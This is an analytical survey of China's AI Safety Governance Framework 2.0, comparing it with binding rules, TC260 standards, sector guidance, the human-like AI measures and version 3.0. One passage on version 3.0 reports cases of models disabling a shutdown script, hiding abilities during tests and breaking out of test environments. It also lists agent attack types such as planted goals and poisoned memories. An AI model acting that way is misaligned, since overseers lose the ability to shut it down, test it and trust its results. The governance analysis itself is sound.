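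### Proposals for legislators, regulators and standards bodies

The governance measures in Framework 2.0 included work on the legal framework for AI, but this added little to existing plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the State Council had repeatedly indicated that AI legislation was being drafted, and the AI Plus policy had called for progress on it three weeks before Framework 2.0.

Framework 2.0 called on sector regulators to adopt its grading system and adapt it to their own fields through standards and regulations. A health regulator, for instance, could decide which hospital uses of AI count as a major risk and what a hospital must do about them. TC260 has no authority over these regulators, so the proposal depended on their cooperation.

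The main proposals for standards and testing bodies were an "AI safety assessment system" and shared databases of risks. Grading also needed a detailed method, which TC260 could start on itself. Ten days after the release, it invited organizations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. Sheehan and Singer compared Framework 2.0 with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

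### Comparison with the binding rules

The table compares Framework 2.0 with the binding AI rules in force when TC260 released it.

| Subject | Framework 2.0 | Binding AI rules, September 2025 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | Labels, tracing and watermarks | Labels and metadata required, watermarks encouraged | Mostly repeats |
| Illegal content | Countermeasures against harmful output | Providers must stop, remove and report it | Repeats |
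| Personal data | Data protection, advice to users on sensitive data | Consent or another legal ground for use in training | Mostly repeats |
| Deepfake detection | Detection tools for government information and court evidence | Platforms check metadata, with no minimum detection rate | Extends |
| Emotional dependence | Named as a social and ethical risk | Ban on algorithms that lead users into addiction | Extends |
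| Risk grading | Five levels for all kinds of AI | Filing for services that can influence public opinion | Extends |
| Weapons knowledge | Sensitive data kept out of training | General ban on illegal content | No specific counterpart |
| Loss of control | Human control, emergency stops | None | No counterpart |
| Flaws in open-weight models | Assessment of how flaws spread | None | No counterpart |

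Companies had to meet the requirements in the first three rows even without the framework. Most of what was new is in the last three rows. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) summarizes a *Science* article in which a group of Chinese legal and industry experts write that China's rules focus on providers of AI services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. A laboratory could therefore publish a model's weights without assessing any of the risks in the last three rows.

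TC260's other documents did little to fill the gap. GB/T 45654-2025 had dropped TC260-003's advice on extreme risks. TC260 also issued guidelines on emergency response for generative AI in the same month as Framework 2.0, but Concordia AI found that they mention AI-assisted cyberattacks briefly and do not mention loss of control.

### A companion chatbot in September 2025

A company that wanted to launch a companion chatbot built on an open-weight model had two clear legal duties. It had to file the service with the provincial CAC office before opening it to the public, and it had to label the chatbot's output.

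Framework 2.0 added advice on an emergency stop. The company could have built a switch that ended every conversation at once, but no rule required one.

Framework 2.0 also warned that human-like products can make users emotionally dependent and so influence their behavior. Companies were already legally required to address part of this risk, because Article 8 of the algorithm provisions prohibited models that lead users into addiction. The framework's warning also covered users who become attached to a chatbot, and follow its advice on money or family, without spending excessive time on it. The ban on addiction probably did not apply to them.

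Meanwhile, under AI Plus, ministries and provinces were to speed up development of companionship apps. The company could reasonably have concluded that the government wanted its product and had some worries about it, but had not yet decided what to require. China's first rules specifically for such services came later, as Dong and Wang (2026) explain in a Chinese law article.

### Domestic or foreign readers

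Sheehan and Singer consider whether TC260 wrote Framework 2.0 mainly for foreign governments or for Chinese ministries and companies, and conclude that the audience was primarily domestic. If they are right, the document is better evidence of what those ministries and companies would have to do later. Had it been written mainly for foreign governments, its warnings about extreme risks might have been diplomacy and of little use for predicting Chinese rules.

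There is good evidence that version 2.0 was intended to reach a foreign audience. Like version 1.0, it came with an official English translation, and its drafters restated the link to the Global AI Governance Initiative. They proposed sharing information about AI threats across borders and, according to Geopolitechs, developing global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) introduced the framework to English readers of the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily as a guide to international cooperation. The article shows how China promoted the framework abroad, but it is weak evidence of why TC260 wrote it.

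Sheehan and Singer cite the place and time of the release as signs of a domestic purpose. China launched the framework at a national cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, and used the UN meetings to present a different initiative on international AI cooperation. They also argue that version 1.0 led to domestic standards, though work on many of these had begun before it appeared.

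The grading system is stronger evidence. Chinese sector regulators were supposed to adapt it, so foreign governments had little use for it, and TC260 began recruiting drafters for the matching national standard within days.

Chinese commentary on the framework makes it less likely, though still possible, that the drafters meant the grading system for Chinese regulators and the passages on weapons and loss of control for foreigners. In a Chinese-language explainer, Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates. Jiang quotes a commentary on the CAC's website in which Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory made a similar point. Both commentaries presented these risks to Chinese readers as a serious part of the document, though neither committed the CAC to a rule.

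## Standards, binding rules and version 3.0, September 2025 to December 2026

Framework 2.0 was the current edition for one day short of a year. In that time TC260 drafted several standards on the same subjects, and Chinese regulators issued new rules on AI. Commentators have read the framework in three ways, which lead to different expectations about what should have happened next.

### Three readings of the framework

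In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 of the framework a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow. Version 2.0 had the same status. In the Chinese transcript, reposted in Huaqiao Net's *News 1+1* (2026), he goes further and says that regulators can measure a company against the framework, so the company should meet it first.

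Sheehan and Singer see version 2.0 as an "actionable roadmap" for technical standards and other regulatory tools. The newsletter Geopolitechs wrote that version 1.0 was useful mainly as preparation for more detailed rules. It also observed in September 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules, and was instead maintaining its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

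| Reading | Held by | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Wen | Companies adopt the advice by choice, and regulators consult it when they supervise | Regulators ignore the advice or make it compulsory |
| Standards roadmap | Sheehan and Singer | TC260 soon writes standards that use its categories | The standards use other categories or were already under way |
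| Groundwork for rules | Geopolitechs | Binding rules take up its proposals at some point | Rules keep drawing on other sources |

The groundwork reading is hard to refute because it has no deadline. The guidance reading is also hard to test, because a regulator who consults the framework during an inspection leaves no public trace. Wen gives no example of a regulator doing so. The roadmap reading is the easiest to check, because TC260 publishes its drafts.

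### The grading standard

On 15 July 2026 TC260 published a draft standard on classifying and grading AI applications for comment. It had sought drafters for the standard ten days after releasing Framework 2.0. According to China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira, a company applying the method first classifies its application by scenario, task, and how capable and autonomous the system is. It then assesses the likelihood and severity of each harm and places the application at one of five risk levels. If the risks fall at different levels, the strictest applies. A hospital triage system that posed little danger to computer networks but a major danger to patients would therefore count as a major risk overall. The company must repeat the process when circumstances change.

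The draft has the same number of levels as Framework 2.0, with nearly the same names. It keeps two of the framework's three criteria, the scenario and the level of intelligence. It replaces the third, scale of use, with the type of task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling a machine. Scale could still matter when a company judges severity.

The matching levels are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because China's Emergency Response Law has long sorted disasters and accidents into four grades, from "general" to "especially major". Both TC260 texts use those four names and add "low" at the bottom. The draft also groups risks into five domains, rather than the three categories in Framework 2.0: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. Apart from the reference to derivative risks, this list is closer to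 the application risks in version 1.0.

China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, both give the comment deadline as 13 September 2027, and the database lists the standard as still in consultation. The year may be a misprint for 2026, which would have allowed exactly 60 days for comment, a normal period for a national standard. A 14-month period would be extraordinary.

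The standard will probably be a recommended one, with no legal force of its own. China Briefing expects state-owned enterprises and regulated sectors to write it into their tenders before any law requires it. China Briefing also thinks regulators could later attach filing, assessment or licensing duties to the upper levels, though nothing in the draft requires them to.

### The practice guide of January 2026

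TC260 uses Framework 2.0 most clearly in a draft practice guide on the safety of AI applications. Practice guides are advisory texts from the committee's secretariat and rank below national standards. The draft covers an application from planning to retirement. A bank that wanted AI to help with loan decisions would plan the project roughly as follows.

1. It identifies the risks, consulting Framework 2.0, and sorts them into the framework's three categories of inherent, application and derivative risks.
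2. It grades the application at one of five levels, consulting the national standard on grading.
3. It assesses the safety "maturity" of each organization that will build or run the system. Any organization that scores below the application's risk level must improve or make way for another.
4. It plans how staff could take over from the system at once, return to an earlier version or shut it down.
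5. It names one person with primary responsibility and arranges to record key decisions, such as the choice of model.

The first step cites the framework by name. The third goes well beyond the framework, since a bank might have to drop a supplier that scores poorly. The fourth turns the framework's advice on emergency stops and rollbacks into items on a project plan.

In January 2026 the bank could not have completed the second and third steps as written, because it needed three documents and only Framework 2.0 was available. The grading standard had no public draft yet. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, TC260 did not add a standard for assessing maturity to its work program until June.

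TC260 also took the guide's definitions of "agent", "adversarial attack" and "data poisoning" from Framework 2.0. But it did not include the framework in the guide's normative references, the documents whose provisions form part of the text. The summary lists three laws, the three AI rules and the labeling measures as the guide's basis, and does not mention the framework either.

The list of drafters is relevant to the framework's appeal to sector regulators, whom TC260 cannot command. The drafters include data or statistics centers under the health, education and emergency management authorities, and two of the largest state banks. These bodies do not make rules for their sectors, but the ministries above them do.

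### Sector documents and a mandatory standard for agents

TC260 has begun to do some of the sector work itself. *Safety Standards for AI in Six Fields Will Soon Open for Comment* (Daily News Digest, 2026) reports that TC260's AI working group met in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 and voted on whether to move six documents to the public comment stage. They cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. All six are guidance technical documents, so they will be advisory.

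The sector documents are linked to Framework 2.0 indirectly, through the general guide. Under the January draft, organizations should follow the general guide first and their sector's document in addition, and the general guide refers them to the framework for identifying risks. The report of the July meeting mentions each sector's own risks and regulatory needs but not the framework.

The committee had also released separate practice guides for health care and education for comment in June. Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) notes that the health care draft keeps physicians as the decision-makers. This applies the framework's principle that people should retain the final decision, although a health regulator could easily have reached the same rule without it.

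The July meeting also discussed a planned standard on basic safety requirements for AI agents, which are systems that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Because the standard would be mandatory, it would matter more than anything else on the agenda. If TC260 completes it, Sheehan and Singer will have been right that China would turn such guidance into binding technical standards, at least for agents.

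The timing complicates their reading, however, because standards work on agents and robots came before the framework gave them their own categories. Framework 2.0 defined agents, but TC260 made them a separate category of risk only in version 3.0, two months after the working group had discussed the mandatory standard. A TC260 research report on safety standards for industrial embodied AI, meaning AI built into robots and other machines that act in the physical world, came out in March 2026, half a year before embodied AI got its own category in the framework.

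### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

The National People's Congress Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, six weeks after Framework 2.0, with effect from 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, computing power and training data, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It gives companies no duties. Its wording is too general to trace to the framework, since it does not mention risk levels, an emergency stop or human control.

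The amendment still matters for later rules because the CAC can now cite a clause about AI in a national law as a legal basis. The clause is probably too general to support new duties for companies on its own, but the CAC could cite it alongside more specific laws. The amended law also has heavier penalties for breaches involving data and prohibited content, as China Briefing notes. Because the AI rules leave most of their penalties to higher laws, breaking them can now bring heavier penalties even though the rules themselves haven't changed.

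China has made less progress toward a general AI law. China Briefing reports that the authorities dropped one from the 2025 legislative agenda and chose pilots, standards and targeted rules instead. Framework 2.0 and the AI Plus policy both called for legislation, but China still had no general AI law when TC260 replaced version 2.0.

### Rules on human-like AI

The first new rule to cover a risk named in Framework 2.0 concerns companion chatbots and similar services. The lull that Geopolitechs had described lasted only about three more months, until the CAC published a draft of the rule on 27 December 2025. The CAC and four other bodies, responsible for planning, industry, public security and market regulation, issued the final version, as interim measures, on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to a weekly digest from a state research center for industrial control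 security.

Article 2 of the CAC's draft covers services that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating to interact emotionally with the public. Framework 2.0 had warned of emotional dependence through "anthropomorphic interaction", a phrase English-language commentary also uses for the subject of the measures. The draft would have barred providers from designing a service to induce dependence or control users' psychology, and would have required them to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. For the companion app described earlier, the framework's advice of September 2025 had become law ten months later.

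This is the best evidence for the groundwork reading, but the rule also draws on older law. Article 1 of the draft gives its legal basis as the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, three other laws and several regulations, including one on protecting minors online. The ban on algorithms that lead users into addiction dates from 2022. The framework may have helped put emotional dependence on the agenda, or the CAC may already have been working on the subject and let TC260 mention it.

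### The financial regulator

On 18 June 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, issued 32-point guidance on how they should develop and use AI. According to Merits & Tree's summary, institutions should classify and grade their AI risks, control which high-risk applications may go into use, and set up human supervision and intervention at key points of those applications. The guidance takes the form of "guiding opinions", which rank below a departmental rule. But the regulator also said its branches would supervise compliance and punish violations severely, so most banks would treat the guidance as mandatory.

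The guidance closely resembles Framework 2.0 in places. The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI recommended a human control system "at critical stages", and the guidance calls for human intervention at key points. The framework also called for sector regulators to adapt its grading system, and in this guidance a sector regulator tells institutions to grade their risks. However, the summary mentions neither the framework's five levels nor its criteria.

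Banks had graded risks for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI, and the guidance makes AI part of their existing risk management. In its AI Plus policy, the State Council had also called for "categorized and graded management" of AI. A financial regulator has much stronger reasons to follow the State Council than to follow a technical committee on cybersecurity.

### One regulator behind both

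Most of these texts come from a small group. The CAC guided the framework and led the work on the human-like AI measures, and its data and technology support center helped write both the January practice guide and version 3.0. A proposal in the framework may later appear in a rule or standard because the same officials had planned both, as they probably had with labeling, so the order of publication doesn't show whether the framework led to the later text.

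The January guide withstands this objection best, because it cites Framework 2.0 and borrows its definitions, so its drafters certainly used the document. The grading standard is weaker evidence, because TC260 called for drafters so soon after the release that it had probably planned the standard while it was still writing the framework. The financial guidance comes from a regulator outside the group, but the AI Plus policy is a likelier source for it. A common plan explains the overlap with the human-like AI measures at least as well as the framework's influence does.

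A company trying to anticipate regulation may not care which explanation is right. If the framework reveals what officials intend to do, it is useful as a forecast even if it doesn't influence them. The forecast was uneven, though, and companies still had only advice on the extreme risks. The amended law, the human-like AI measures and the financial guidance do not specifically address weapons knowledge in training data or flaws in open-weight models, two of the newest subjects in Framework 2.0. The financial guidance requires human intervention in the running of banks and insurers, but not as a safeguard against an AI that resists control.

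### Version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. The official announcement, carried by Xinhuanet as *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), again names the CAC as the guiding body. It lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support center first among the drafters, whereas CNCERT/CC organized the work on version 2.0.

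TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) largely keeps the structure of version 2.0. It retains the three categories of risk, the pairing of risks with technical countermeasures, the governance measures and the guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life. It still grades risk by scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and has appendices on grading and trustworthy AI.

The main addition is a third appendix on managing the risks of agents, which is longer than the other two together. The new category for agents covers four kinds of failure: stolen credentials or too much access granted by the owner, misread instructions or goals planted by an attacker, compromised tools, and false or stolen memories. The category for embodied AI adds failures of perception, physical injury, emotional manipulation by human-like machines, and faults that spread through a fleet of vehicles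 or robots.

TC260 also describes loss of control more concretely, with a boxed passage based on industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. In the preface, it warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

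Regulatory sandboxes are the most notable new policy tool. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under official supervision, usually on a limited scale and with some rules relaxed. TC260 names sandboxes in its first principle, as a way to allow mistakes and correct them, and devotes one of the five governance measures to them. A sandbox needs a regulator with the power to relax rules, so TC260 cannot create a sandbox by itself.

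Version 3.0 says little about law. Its fifth principle calls for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, without singling out a general AI law. China National Radio's *Key Points of Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's role as improving rules, standards, monitoring and assessment. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's support center, lists gaps he wants to close, including the lack of routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. His focus on testing and technical compliance suggests that more standards are more likely in the near term than a new law.

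### The authority of a replaced edition

A new edition each September suits a fast-moving field but gives each edition little time to acquire authority. The 18 months allowed for drafting a recommended standard are six months longer than an edition stays current. For example, TC260 began recruiting drafters for the grading standard under version 2.0 and had not finished the standard when version 3.0 came out.

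The replacement was less disruptive than it might have been because version 3.0 repeats much of version 2.0. A company that sorted its risks into the three categories in early 2026 does not have to start again. Where a standard and the framework differ, companies will probably follow the standard, which is more detailed and more likely to appear in a contract or an inspection. For example, version 3.0 lists scale of use among its grading criteria, while the draft standard TC260 published two months earlier lists type of task instead.

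The draft of the January guide cites version 2.0 by number, including the numbered entries in its glossary. Unless TC260 updates those references, companies that follow the guide will look up their risks in the old edition, which lacks version 3.0's separate category for agents.
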